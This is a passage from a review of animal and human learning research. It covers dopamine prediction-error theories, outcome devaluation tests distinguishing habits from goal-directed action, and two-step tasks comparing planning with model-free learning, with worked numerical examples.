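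They also suggest that movement-related dopamine throughout the striatum may be an action prediction error. Evidence from the dorsolateral striatum, a region often linked to habits, makes this less certain. Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, recorded dopamine there while mice learned to turn a wheel according to where a pattern appeared on a screen. The wheel movements had a negligible effect on the dopamine signal, which resembled a reward prediction error based on only part of the task. Some mice learned a response to patterns on one side and made the opposite response when they saw none there. In these mice, dopamine rose for patterns on the side they had learned about, even though the mice were equally accurate on both sides.

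### When one neutral sound predicts another

If dopamine carried only reward and action prediction errors, it should have nothing to report when a resting rat hears two meaningless sounds. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, tested this with sensory preconditioning, which has three stages:

1. Rats hear sound A followed by B, and sound C followed by D, with no food.
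2. B now comes with food, and D does not.
3. The rats hear A and C again without food.

The rats never received A and food together, so a rat that goes to the food port during A in the last stage must somehow combine the knowledge that A leads to B with the knowledge that B leads to food. The rats spent more time at the port during A than during C. Silencing the lateral orbitofrontal cortex removed this difference, but the rats still responded more to B than to D.

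The new finding comes from the first stage, when all four sounds initially triggered dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens and the dorsomedial striatum. The responses shrank with repetition, and those to B and D, which the rats could predict, shrank faster and further. To test whether familiarity explained this, the researchers reversed the order for another five rats, playing B before A and D before C. The response to B and D returned at once. For six more rats, they swapped the second sounds, so that D followed A and B followed C. Dopamine rose again, though more slowly. Both sounds were familiar and the rats could expect a second sound, so the signal depended on which sound they expected.

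A reward prediction error cannot produce this pattern if the sounds have no value. The reward and the values before and after each sound are all 0, so the error is 0 however surprising the sound is. Yet the same recording sites in the accumbens showed an ordinary reward prediction error in the second stage, when the response moved from the food to sound B.

This result is a problem for the view that dopamine trains stored values while some other system builds the map. Knowing that sound A leads to sound B is part of a map, and the rats later used that knowledge to look for food. Storing a separate value for each type of reward, as in *Reward Bases*, does not explain the result, because neither sound was a reward. A successor representation fits better, because errors in predicting the next event are enough to train it.

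The sounds themselves probably had no value for the rats. They could have had some if new sounds are worth attending to, or if the rats had learned beforehand that sounds in general tend to mean food. But Costa and colleagues argue that animals will not work for sounds trained in this way, and that the response to A and C should have grown if those sounds were rewarding in themselves.

The recordings do not show that dopamine caused the rats to link the sounds. Earlier optogenetic experiments showed that dopamine activity is necessary and sufficient for learning in a similar task, but they alone could not distinguish an error signal from a general boost to learning. The two kinds of evidence therefore support each other. Unexpectedly, in the last stage, dopamine responded about as strongly to A as to C in rats with a working orbitofrontal cortex, even though the rats behaved differently toward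 the two sounds. Bulk dopamine release in these regions evidently does not reflect everything the rats know.

### Rival accounts of the same signal

Novelty accounts are based on the finding that unfamiliar events trigger dopamine whether or not they matter. Kutlu and colleagues (2022) showed that the accumbens dopamine response to a neutral cue fades as mice get used to it, and that the mice then learn more slowly when the cue starts to predict something. Raising or lowering the dopamine response during familiarisation changed later learning in both directions. Novelty therefore affects learning through dopamine, but it cannot explain why familiar sounds triggered dopamine again when Costa and colleagues rearranged them.

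Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, reject reward prediction error. They propose that animals learn by working backwards from important events. After a reward, for example, the animal searches its memory for what came before and checks whether that event precedes rewards more often than chance would predict. In their account, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning.

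The forward and backward probabilities can be very different. Suppose a mouse hears 100 tones and receives 10 rewards, each just after a tone. The forward probability, that a tone is followed by a reward, is 10%, while the backward probability, that a reward was preceded by a tone, is 100%. The mouse can recover the forward probability by multiplying the backward one by the ratio of rewards to tones, which gives 1 × 10/100 = 0.1.

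This theory also reproduced blocking and other classic results in simulations, so Jeong and colleagues designed experiments for which the theories make different predictions. They gave inexperienced mice drops of sugar water at random times, about every 12 seconds. A reward prediction error should be largest for the first drops and decline slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so the growth did not seem to come from slowly learning that sugar is good. In another test, a cue that was no longer followed by sugar still triggered dopamine well after the mice had stopped licking in response to it. The simplest error model predicts that the dopamine response and the licking disappear together.

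Defenders of prediction errors reply that these tests refute only versions of the theory that poorly describe what the animal believes its situation to be. Qian and colleagues supported this with a 2025 experiment, whose data *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) analyses further. Mice learned that an odour predicted a reward, then received extra rewards either without warning or after a different odour. In both cases the original odour came before a smaller share of all rewards, so backward learning predicts a weaker response to it. Licking and dopamine fell only when the extra rewards came without warning. A temporal-difference model that also assigned value to the time between trials reproduced this result.

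A newer test supports the other side. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026), mice learned that two tones each brought sugar half the time. One group then heard tone A without sugar until they stopped licking. A second group also heard tone A without sugar, but these trials were mixed with others on which tone B still brought sugar. After both tones had gone unrewarded, the researchers made each tone bring sugar half the time again. The first group began licking to A again within a few trials, but the second group relearned it as slowly as they had originally learned it, and 40% of them never did. Rewards that came without A seemed to have erased the memory. When the researchers silenced dopamine cells as those rewards arrived, the memory survived.

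Many theorists explain quick relearning by supposing that the animal assigns the unrewarded trials to a separate hidden context, which leaves the original memory intact. To test this, the researchers gave another group of mice several days of A alone, without sugar, before any sessions with B and sugar. The original memory of A should have been protected by the time B was introduced, but these mice also relearned A slowly. This result rules out the hidden-context models that the researchers considered, but it does not resolve the difficulty that Qian and colleagues found. Neither side yet has a model that clearly accounts for both experiments.

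The time between rewards poses a separate problem for prediction-error models. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reports that mice needed about 94 pairings of a tone and sugar when trials were a minute apart, but only about 9 when they were ten minutes apart, so the total training time was about the same. The dopamine response to the tone also appeared sooner with the longer gap, after 3.6 pairings instead of 36. Backward learning explains this naturally, because in that theory the time since the last reward sets how much the mouse learns from the next one. A prediction-error model can match the data if its learning rate rises with the interval, but in the standard version the modeller chooses that rate freely.

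### What an error signal reveals about the learner

A prediction error shows that the animal had a prediction, but that prediction can come from a stored value or from a plan. Dudhabhate and Costa cite evidence that the dopamine response to a particular food drops immediately when the animal stops wanting it, so the predictions behind the signal can reflect the food's current value. A textbook reward prediction error in the accumbens therefore does not prove that learning is model-free. An error about neutral sounds does not prove that the rat is planning either, because the rat may learn part of a map and never use it.

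Dopamine measurements are more informative when researchers also know where the dopamine acts and what the animal does when they interfere with it. The results from the tail of the striatum are good evidence for a process that strengthens repeated actions without storing value, and those from sensory preconditioning are good evidence that dopamine is involved in learning how events are connected. To find out which kind of knowledge controls a given lever press, experimenters still have to change the outcome or the rule and watch what the animal does.

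None of these experiments measured awareness. Dopamine neurons would fire as the formula predicts whether a monkey felt pleasure at unexpected juice or felt nothing. In *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, Schultz (2015) separates the role of rewards in learning from the emotions they cause, which he describes as difficult to investigate in animals.

Stimulating the tail changed the mice's choices without attracting or repelling them, but this doesn't show that they learned without feeling anything. An animal that is indifferent to a place could still be having many kinds of experience, and these mice heard the sounds, made the turns and tasted the water as usual. Even if the dopamine signal never entered awareness, it could be training an animal that was aware of everything else.

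## Behavioural tests: does the animal act for the outcome or from habit?

A rat pressing a lever for food looks much the same whether it presses because it wants the food or out of habit. To tell the difference, experimenters change something about the reward and then watch what the rat does before it can learn anything new.

### Learning a maze without food

In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik reported an experiment in which hungry rats ran once a day through a maze with 14 junctions. Each junction had one path onward and one dead end, and entering a dead end counted as an error. One group found food at the end of the maze every day, and its errors fell steadily. A second group never found food there, and its errors fell only a little. A third group found no food for the first ten days and made about as many errors as the second. It found food at the end on day 11, and the next day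 its errors dropped to about the level of the first group.

According to most theories of learning at the time, practice strengthens connections between situations and movements. The review *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes a favourite analogy for this, a telephone switchboard connecting incoming signals to outgoing ones. Tolman mocked the idea that a rat learns to respond more and more "helplessly" to whatever it meets in the maze.

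The third group's sudden improvement refuted the view that animals learn only what a reward has strengthened. These rats could not have learned the whole route from a single meal, because the rats that found food from the first day needed many more trips to do as well. The third group must have learned a good deal about the maze before it contained any food.

It is less clear that these rats learned without any reward. The experimenters took them out of the maze when they reached the end, which may have been mildly rewarding, and even the rats that never found food made somewhat fewer errors over time. The experiment also did not show what the rats had learned. According to *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* (2024), Tolman's 1948 article on "cognitive maps" is widely acclaimed as an early demonstration that behaviourism could not explain the evidence. But the rats in the 1930 experiment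 only had to follow a route they had already walked, so they did not need a map for finding new ones. A successor representation, like the one Menezes and colleagues simulated, might have been enough.

### Making the food unwanted

Around 1980, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed a test that works the other way round, by spoiling a reward the rat already works for. Outcome devaluation usually has five steps:

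1. The rat learns to press a lever for a particular food.
2. The experimenters take the lever away and make the food unwanted. They either let the rat eat it and then inject lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill, or let the rat eat its fill just before the test.
3. They return the lever, but pressing it now produces nothing.
4. They compare the number of presses with those of a rat whose food is still good, or with the same rat's presses on a lever for another food.
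5. They offer the food again, to check that the rat really has stopped wanting it.

The third step is important because the lever delivers no food. If it did, even a rat pressing from habit would soon slow down, because each press would bring something unpleasant and lower the stored value of pressing. Without food, the rat can't learn during the test that this lever now leads to a bad result. It can know this only by combining two things it learned separately, that the lever produces this food and that this food is no longer worth having. The lack of food also makes rats press less, but it does so in both conditions, so it can't explain a difference between them.

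Some experimenters test animals both without and with food rewards in one session. In *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation*, rats ate as much as they liked of one kind of pellet, then had a lever that did nothing for five minutes and delivered food for the next 25. The first five minutes test what the rats already know, while the remaining 25 also let them learn.

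In an early experiment, Adams and Dickinson gave rats one food for pressing a lever and another for free, then put them off one of the two foods by making them ill after they ate it. Rats made ill after the earned food pressed less than rats made ill after the free food. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone could not explain the difference. The rats must have known which food the lever produced.

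Adams then varied the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less once the pellets were associated with illness. Rats that had earned 500 pellets pressed about as much as rats whose pellets had not been associated with illness. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* reports that many later studies replicated this finding. The finding became the standard evidence that practice turns goal-directed actions into habits.

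### Damage to two parts of the striatum

Henry Yin, Barbara Knowlton, Bernard Balleine and their colleagues found that these two kinds of control depend on different parts of the striatum. In a 2004 study, they trained rats long enough for normal animals to ignore devaluation. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, the outer part of the upper striatum, still pressed a lever less for food that had become unwanted. In 2005, they reported that damage to the back of the dorsomedial striatum, the part nearer the middle of the brain, had the opposite effect. After training that left normal rats sensitive to devaluation, rats with this damage pressed just as much for the unwanted food.

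These opposite effects are hard to explain with a single process that strengthens or weakens with practice. If long training erased the rat's memory of the food, damage to the dorsolateral striatum should not preserve that memory. But the researchers damaged the dorsolateral striatum before training, so the rats might never have formed a habit, or might have learned the task in an unusual way. The 2004 experiment therefore could not show whether a rat that already has a habit still knows what its action produces.

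### Tasting the food in a new state

Experimenters can also change a food's value by making the animal hungrier, less hungry or thirsty. An animal that plans and senses its needs accurately should adjust its behaviour immediately, but rats often don't.

*The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* reviews an experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for a sugar solution. When the experimenters made the rats thirsty instead of hungry, the rats worked harder for the solution only if they had already had a chance to drink it while thirsty. Similarly, rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry pressed less when they were no longer hungry only after they had eaten the food in that state.

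Balleine's 1992 experiments, which *Animal emotion* describes, found the same thing when rats went from not hungry to hungry. Rats that were not hungry learned to press a lever for an unfamiliar food, either high-protein pellets or a starchy solution. When Balleine later tested them without rewards, hungry rats pressed no more than rats that were not hungry. But rats that had already tried the food while hungry did press more if they were hungry during the test. Researchers call this incentive learning, because the animal learns how valuable an outcome is in a particular state of need. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* also reports it in mice.

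So a rat can know that a lever produces pellets and still press at the wrong rate for its present needs, because hunger does not directly update the value it assigns to the pellets. This complicates the idea that reward is a fall in drive, since the food would reduce the rat's drive whether or not the rat had eaten it while hungry before. Both could be true if drive determines how rewarding the food is when the rat eats it, and the rat then relies on its memory of that meal. Some researchers think the rat also has to feel how good the food is, but these experiments show only that it has to eat or drink it.

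Failing to adjust after a change in hunger is therefore not enough to show that an animal is acting from habit. Adams-style tests mostly avoid this problem because the rat either eats the food until it is full or falls ill after eating it, so it has some experience of the food's new value.

### A salt cue that changed at once

Some responses can change before the animal tastes the outcome again. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013), 12 rats learned that when a lever appeared, a very salty solution, about three times as salty as seawater, would flow into their mouths through a tube. A second lever, on the opposite wall, was followed by sugar solution, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats did not have to press any of the levers, so this was Pavlovian learning, in which one event predicts another whatever the animal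 does.

The rats hated the salt, and when its lever appeared, they turned away from it and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall. After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with drugs that made them short of sodium, a state they had never experienced. The next day the salt lever appeared again, without any salt.

The first time the rats saw the salt lever after becoming short of sodium, they went straight to it and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it, although none had tasted the salt since the shortage began. Most also made the tongue movements that rats make when they taste something sweet. The rats approached the sugar lever about as much as before and still ignored the third lever. Several days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the salt lever lost much of its attraction, again before they had retasted the salt.

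A single stored value for the lever cannot explain why the rat approaches it. Every pairing had been unpleasant, so the value was negative, and no good experience had raised it. One explanation is planning, in which the rat expects the lever to bring a salty taste, works out that salt would be good for it now, and approaches.

Robinson and Berridge prefer a different account, using the formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. Leaving out later rewards, it can be written as:

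present attraction of the cue = learned value + log κ

Here κ is a number that depends on the state of the body. In the state in which the rat learned about the cue, κ is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the learned value does not change. If the learned value is −2 and a shortage of sodium raises κ to 100, the natural logarithm is about 4.6 and the attraction becomes about +2.6. Adding the logarithm is essential because multiplying −2 by a larger positive number would only make the lever more repulsive.

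The formula doesn't specify which cues a shortage of sodium affects, though it looks simpler than planning. If the shortage added 4.6 to the value of every cue, the third lever would go from 0 to 4.6 and become more attractive than the salt lever. The rats ignored the third lever, so the adjustment must apply only to cues for salt. The brain therefore needs to store the fact that the salt lever goes with salt, not just that it goes with something bad. Robinson and Berridge accept this, and say that the change requires a memory of the salty taste but not a memory that salt was ever good.

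That is still less than full planning. The need-based weighting in *Reward Bases* would be enough to produce it without any search through possible actions. The experiment involved only one step, from lever to salt, so it cannot distinguish this kind of quick adjustment from a search. A better test would put the salt at the end of a route the rats had never taken to reach it.

It is unclear why these rats did not need to taste the salt again, when rats pressing levers for food often have to retaste the food first. Salt may be a special case, because rats seem to be born with a tendency to seek a salty taste when they lack sodium, but may have to learn which foods help with hunger or thirst. This can't be the whole explanation, because Robinson and Berridge cite experiments in which rats short of sodium did not work harder for salt until they had tasted it again.

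The kind of response may matter too. Rats approach and nibble a cue for food without any training, whereas pressing a lever to obtain food is an arbitrary action whose value they have to work out or remember. But the two kinds of response can be hard to tell apart. Robinson and Berridge also cite a 1968 study in which a shortage of sodium immediately made rats press more on a lever associated with salt. They point out that the lever was both a cue for salt and a means of getting it, so the rats may have been drawn to the lever itself.

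### Does practice create habits?

The strongest recent evidence that it does comes from mice. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) held the animals' heads still so that later studies could record from the same brain cells throughout training. The mice pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. In the final stage of training, a new reward became available after 30 seconds on average, and the next press collected it. One group had two days of this stage and the other had seven.

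Before each test, the mice drank as much as they wanted of either the flavour they had been earning or the other one. Mice with two days of training then pressed less if they had just drunk the flavour they had been earning. Mice with seven days of training pressed about as much whichever flavour they had drunk.

A second test changed the rule for getting the drink instead of the drink's value. The drink now came automatically every 20 seconds, but any press restarted the wait. The mice with less training soon pressed less and collected more of the drink. Those with more training kept pressing, which delayed the drink, and they still pressed more than the others in a short test the next day.

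The researchers also silenced cells in the dorsolateral striatum, but only during the tests. This made mice with seven days of training sensitive to both changes. The cells had worked normally throughout training, so these mice had presumably formed the habit in the usual way and still knew enough about the outcome to act on it. The earlier experiments on damaged brains had not shown this. The drug cannot explain the result, because the control mice received it too. A general reduction in pressing cannot explain the devaluation result either, because the mice with silenced cells still pressed more when they wanted the drink they had been earning.

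Some control mice from the silencing experiment were also used in the main comparison between short and long training, so the two experiments are not completely independent. A separate test checked that filling up on one flavour makes mice prefer the other, but it let them drink for 90 minutes, while the main tests allowed 45. Still, 45 minutes was enough to change the behaviour of mice with less training, and the groups drank similar amounts.

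Much longer training does not always have this effect. Smeets, Minnaard and colleagues (2022), in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, trained 47 rats to press a lever for alcohol and tested them after 50 sessions and again after at least 100. Both times, rats that had just had free access to alcohol pressed much less than rats that had been drinking weak sugar water. This sensitivity did not fall significantly between the two tests, although individual rats varied.

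Alcohol can make rats sleepy, which would also reduce pressing. The result was similar when the researchers halved the strength of the alcohol, but a second lever for a different reward would have been a better check. The schedule may also have mattered. These rats had to press about three times for each reward, so pressing faster brought alcohol sooner. In the mouse experiment, the next reward depended mainly on time, so pressing faster made little difference. Many researchers think habits develop more easily when the rate of pressing has little effect on the rate of reward.

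Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, tried to separate the rate of reward from the total number of rewards. Their rats had two levers, which appeared one at a time and produced different foods. For some rats, a new reward became available every 15 seconds on average, and for others every 90 seconds. After 15 days of training, the researchers paired one of the foods with illness. A second experiment swapped the totals, so that the rats on the faster schedule earned fewer rewards than those on the slower one:

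| Average time until a new reward | Total rewards | Pressed less for the unwanted food? |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | About 1,400 | No |
| 90 seconds | About 470 | Yes |
| 15 seconds | About 470 | Yes |
| 90 seconds | About 1,400 | Yes |

Only the rats that had earned many rewards at a high rate failed to press less after the food was devalued. When pressing produced food again, they too pressed less for the food that had made them ill, so their earlier pressing was not because they still wanted it. Rats on the slower schedule trained far longer to earn 1,400 rewards, yet they remained sensitive to devaluation. Neither many rewards nor long training was therefore enough to create a habit.

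The evidence for the one exception is not strong, though. Each group had only 12 rats. In the first experiment, the effect of devaluation was clear in the rats on the slower schedule and absent in the others, but the difference between these two effects fell just short of statistical significance.

In a third experiment, each rat had a fast lever and a slow lever that produced the same food. Rats that no longer wanted the food pressed both levers much less than rats that still did. Relative to their earlier pressing, they pressed the fast lever slightly more than the slow one, even though they had stopped eating the pellets altogether. Hu and colleagues speculate that frequent rewards strengthen both habit and knowledge of the outcome, so that a single lever press can depend partly on each. If they are right, it may be more useful to ask how much an action depends on habit than whether it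 is a habit.

Sensitivity to devaluation can increase with practice before it declines. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (Iguchi, 2017) reports that rats ignored devaluation after two days of training, responded to it after eight and ignored it again after 16. After two days, the rats could hardly have had a well-practised habit. They may not yet have learned which food the lever produced, or they may have learned only that pressing was generally worthwhile. Hu and colleagues describe earlier work in which rats on a slower reward schedule also became sensitive only after further training.

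The result can also depend on how the food is devalued. *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* studied rats that approach and handle a lever whose appearance predicts food. After long training, the rats responded less to the lever when they were full of the food, but not when the food had been paired with illness in a different place. Full rats are still full during the test, while rats that were ill earlier have to apply what they learned in one place to another. These rats did not have to press the lever to get food, so the result does not directly concern habits, but tests of lever pressing could have the same problem.

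Practice can create habits in rodents, but no fixed amount is enough. The schedule, the number of rewards and the choice of actions all seem to matter.

### Failures to create habits in people

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported that people form habits with practice much as rats do. Their volunteers pressed keys for two snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. When they could press again, those with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while those with three days of training kept pressing for it.

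Other researchers have struggled to repeat this. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) report five failed attempts to produce habits through extended training, two of them with Tricomi's task. Two later groups, led by Pool and Gera, found that people trained for three days were no less sensitive to changes in the outcome's value than people trained for one.

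However, Pool and Gera's groups noticed that most of their volunteers barely changed their behaviour after eating the snack, regardless of how long they had trained. They suggested that the task creates habits so easily that one day of training is enough, and more would have no further effect.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer the simpler explanation that many of these people still wanted the snack. They knew they wouldn't have to eat it during the test, and they could save it for later. Some may have stopped eating before they were full, and others may have pressed the key because they were bored. A person who presses a key to get a snack for the evening is acting for the outcome, but looks like someone acting from habit.

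To test this, the researchers replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds, each worth money to the volunteers. After one or three days of training, they told the volunteers that one of the two would now cost them money. Of the 107 people in the analysis, 71 were in a group that sharply reduced its pressing for that outcome. The other 36 changed less, but most still shifted towards the outcome that paid. Three days of training did not produce more habit-like behaviour than one. The more sensitive group included 31 of the 55 people trained for one day and 40 of the 52 trained for three.

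People who still rated the loss-making outcome as relatively pleasant also changed their behaviour less (correlation 0.32). When the researchers reanalysed the data from Pool's and Gera's groups, they found similar but weaker correlations, of 0.20 and 0.28, between the change in how much people liked the snacks and the change in their pressing. They also found that the usual classification method could misclassify people badly. It put some volunteers in their own study in the "insensitive" group because they had pressed so little to begin with, even though they never pressed for the loss-making outcome during the test.

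This is a convincing criticism of the claim that most people form a habit in one day. It doesn't prove that every volunteer who kept pressing wanted the snack, since correlations of this size leave most of the variation between people unexplained. The new experiment also replaced food with money and the meal with a written warning, and it had no group that ate snacks for comparison. A clear warning about losing money may make people think about their goals in a way that a full stomach does not.

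Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also argue, on theoretical grounds, that a habit that reached full strength after one day would contradict the idea that habits build up through repetition. This argument is less helpful, because if repetition is part of the definition of a habit, no experiment can show that habits form without it.

Habits may have been present in these experiments but hidden, because the volunteers could press in their own time and so had a chance to stop themselves. Hardwick and colleagues removed that chance in an experiment that Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe. People learned which of four responses went with each of four pictures, in either one session or four days of practice. The experimenters then swapped the responses for two of the pictures. People with more practice gave the old response more often when they had very little time to prepare, but not when they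 had longer.

That experiment supports the idea that practice creates habits in people, and suggests that people can usually override those habits if they have a moment to think. It changed the correct response rather than the value of a reward, so it is not directly equivalent to Adams's test.

Weak devaluation is less of a problem in most of the animal experiments, because researchers can check whether a rat still eats the food or works for it. It also cannot easily explain the mouse results, because the same drink before the test reduced pressing in mice with less training and in well-trained mice with a silenced dorsolateral striatum.

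### What an animal that fails the test may still know

An animal that presses a lever just as much after the food is devalued has not necessarily learned model-free. It may still want the food, or may not have discovered how much the food is worth to it in its current state. It may not yet know which food the lever produces. A planner with a limited search, such as Okitsu and Sakai's simulated animal, can also fail the devaluation test.

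Even a true habit might come from repetition alone rather than from a stored value, as in *Habits without values*. A devaluation test cannot distinguish these two kinds of habit, because the animal keeps pressing in both cases. The silenced mice also show that an animal can have a working knowledge of the outcome that its behaviour does not reveal.

The test provides even less evidence about awareness. It counts lever presses, and an animal could keep pressing while fully aware of the lever, the food and the fact that it no longer wants the food. People do this when they reach for a light switch they know is broken. In Hardwick and colleagues' experiment, people who gave the old response when rushed could give the new one when they had more time, so their mistakes did not come from ignorance of the rule. This does not show whether they noticed each mistake as they made it, though the researchers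 could have asked them.

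## Multi-step choices and brain recordings: evidence for planning

A devaluation test gives only a few minutes of useful data, because the animal soon learns that pressing the lever no longer brings a reward. Researchers use the two-step task to compare planning with stored values over hundreds of choices. Each first choice usually leads to one second stage but sometimes to another, and rewards come only at the second stage.

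### A reward that makes a planner switch

Van Swieten, Bogacz and Manohar (2021), in *Hunger improves reinforcement-driven but not planned action*, presented the task to people as a space game. Rocket A flies to, say, a red planet on 70% of trips and to a green planet on the other 30%. Rocket B does the reverse. Each planet has two aliens, and each alien gives a reward with a probability that drifts slowly during the session, so the player has to keep track of which alien is worth visiting.

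Suppose every rocket and alien has a value of 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.5. The player takes rocket A, lands unexpectedly on the green planet and wins 1 point from an alien there. A model-free learner then raises its stored value for rocket A to 0.75 and leaves rocket B at 0.5, so it takes A again.

A planner raises the value of the alien to 0.75 and then works out which rocket is more likely to lead back to it:

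Value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

Value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

The planner switches to B, although A has just led to a win. If A had gone to the red planet as usual and the player had won there, both learners would have taken A again. Trials with a rare transition are therefore the ones that separate them:

| Last trial | Model-free learner tends to | Planner tends to |
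|---|---|---|
| Usual destination, reward | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare destination, reward | Repeat | Switch |
| Usual destination, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Rare destination, no reward | Switch | Repeat |

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, introduced the task in a study of 17 people, who each made about 200 first choices between two unfamiliar symbols. People repeated a choice more often after a reward, as a model-free learner would. But this effect was weaker after a rare transition, whereas a model-free learner would ignore how rare the transition was. Seven of the 17 individually showed clear signs of both model-free and model-based learning.

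The researchers then fitted a model that took a weighted average of the two sets of values. The median weights were 61% for model-free values and 39% for planning. In the rocket example, those weights would give A a value of 0.68 and B a value of 0.57. A typical person would still lean towards repeating the choice, but less strongly than a purely model-free learner.

In brain scans, the prediction-error signal in the ventral striatum reflected planned values as well as stored ones, although under the standard theory it should depend only on stored values. The influence of planned values was stronger in people whose choices looked more like planning. Daw and colleagues concluded that the brain may not have a separate model-free learner, at least for this kind of decision. Scans measure blood oxygen rather than dopamine, so they cannot show which cells combined the two kinds of value.

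### Rats in the two-step task

Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022), in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, used a simpler version for rats. A rat pokes its nose into one of two choice ports. One choice opens the left outcome port 80% of the time and the right outcome port 20% of the time, and the other choice does the reverse. A sound and a light indicate which outcome port is open, so the rat has no second choice. One outcome port gives water on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities swap at unpredictable times.

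All 19 rats chose much as a planner would. Adding several kinds of model-free learning to the researchers' model did not noticeably improve its predictions of the rats' choices. But the rats also tended to repeat recent choices whatever the result, as the theory in *Habits without values* would predict.

Rats in a maze behaved more like people. Hasz and Redish (2018), in *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats*, trained seven rats to make two left-or-right turns on each lap, with the same 80% and 20% transitions. Every lap ended in food after a delay, and the delay at each of the four possible outcomes drifted between laps. Over more than 26,000 laps, a mixture of planning and model-free learning explained the rats' choices better than either alone.

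Practice may explain the difference. Pike, Lowther and Robinson (2021), in *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry*, suggest that rats may show no model-free learning in Miller's task because they train for much longer than people do. However, practice usually has the opposite effect in devaluation tests. The explanation also has little support from studies of people, since van Swieten and colleagues cite evidence that extensive training does not change people's balance between the two strategies. The tasks also differ in other ways, including whether the animal makes a second choice.

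Experimenters have also interfered with the brain regions that might do the planning. In 2017, Miller and two colleagues infused muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into the dorsal (upper) hippocampus of rats doing this task. The hippocampus is essential for remembering places and events. Silencing its dorsal part made the rats' choices less like a planner's. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex for a whole session had a similar effect.

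### Orbitofrontal values and the next choice

A planner in Miller's task uses values in two ways. It compares the values of the two choice ports to decide where to go. It also compares the expected value of an outcome port with the water it gets there, to update that value. These uses are hard to separate in most tasks because the animal chooses and learns about the same objects. They are easier to separate in Miller's task because the rats choose between one pair of ports and learn the values of the other pair.

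Miller and colleagues recorded from 477 units (single cells or small groups) in the orbitofrontal cortex of six rats. Activity in 36% of the units reflected the value of the outcome port the rat had reached. Only 7% reflected the difference in value between the choice ports, and 13% reflected the value of the port the rat had chosen.

In nine other rats, the researchers used light to silence the region at particular times. Silencing it while the rat was at the outcome port made the next choice less like a planner's, but silencing it between that period and the next choice had no detectable effect. Four control rats, whose cells did not respond to light, were unaffected in either period.

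The researchers' model suggests that the rats relied less on a port's history but just as much on its latest result. In the model, a port's new value combines its old value with the latest result, for example with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If a port gives no water, an old value of 0.8 then becomes 0.48, and an old value of 0.2 becomes 0.12. If half of the old value's weight goes to an average value of 0.5 instead, the new values are 0.39 and 0.21, so the port's history makes only half as much difference. A drop of water still adds 0.4.

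The silenced rats showed this pattern. The result they had just seen influenced their next choice as much as usual, but the results of the two trials before it had less influence. The orbitofrontal cortex therefore seems to supply the old value during learning, while some other region makes the choice.

The evidence for this division is good in this task, but the division may not hold elsewhere. Miller and colleagues cite experiments in mice and monkeys where disrupting the orbitofrontal cortex disturbed choices between drinks of different flavours and amounts. In *Role of the hippocampal CA1 region in incremental value learning* (2018), silencing the same region in 11 mice had no significant effect on how quickly they learned simple values. Miller and colleagues suggest that the region may help revise an animal's strategy whenever new information arrives. In their task, this revision happens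 after the outcome and looks like learning, but when an animal chooses between newly offered drinks, it would look like deciding.

### Other ways to produce the same choices

Comparing each trial only with the next can make a model-free learner look like a planner. If the green planet currently gives frequent rewards, the learner will usually have a high stored value for rocket B. When it chooses B, reaches green as usual and is rewarded, it will probably choose B again because B was often rewarded before. When it chooses A, reaches green by a rare transition and is rewarded, A's value rises, but from a lower level, so the learner is less likely to repeat the choice. The effect of the last reward then seems to depend on the transition, although the learner does not use information about transitions. Miller and colleagues dealt with this by estimating the separate effects of several past trials.

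Inferring a hidden state is a more serious problem for the rat experiments. In Miller's task, one outcome port is always good when the other is bad. A rat could learn to distinguish two situations, "left is good" and "right is good", and store a value for each choice in each situation. When right is good, the choice that usually leads right brings water on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of trials, and the other choice on 32%. The rat could learn these rates by trial and error.

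If such a rat thinks the two situations are equally likely, a single reward at the right port raises its estimate of the chance that the right port is the good one to 80%. It then makes the choice that has worked best in that situation, even if its last choice was the other one. It switches after a rare reward, as a planner does, but without working out where either choice leads. Miller's model of planning is similar to this strategy because it lowers the value of one outcome port whenever the other gives water.

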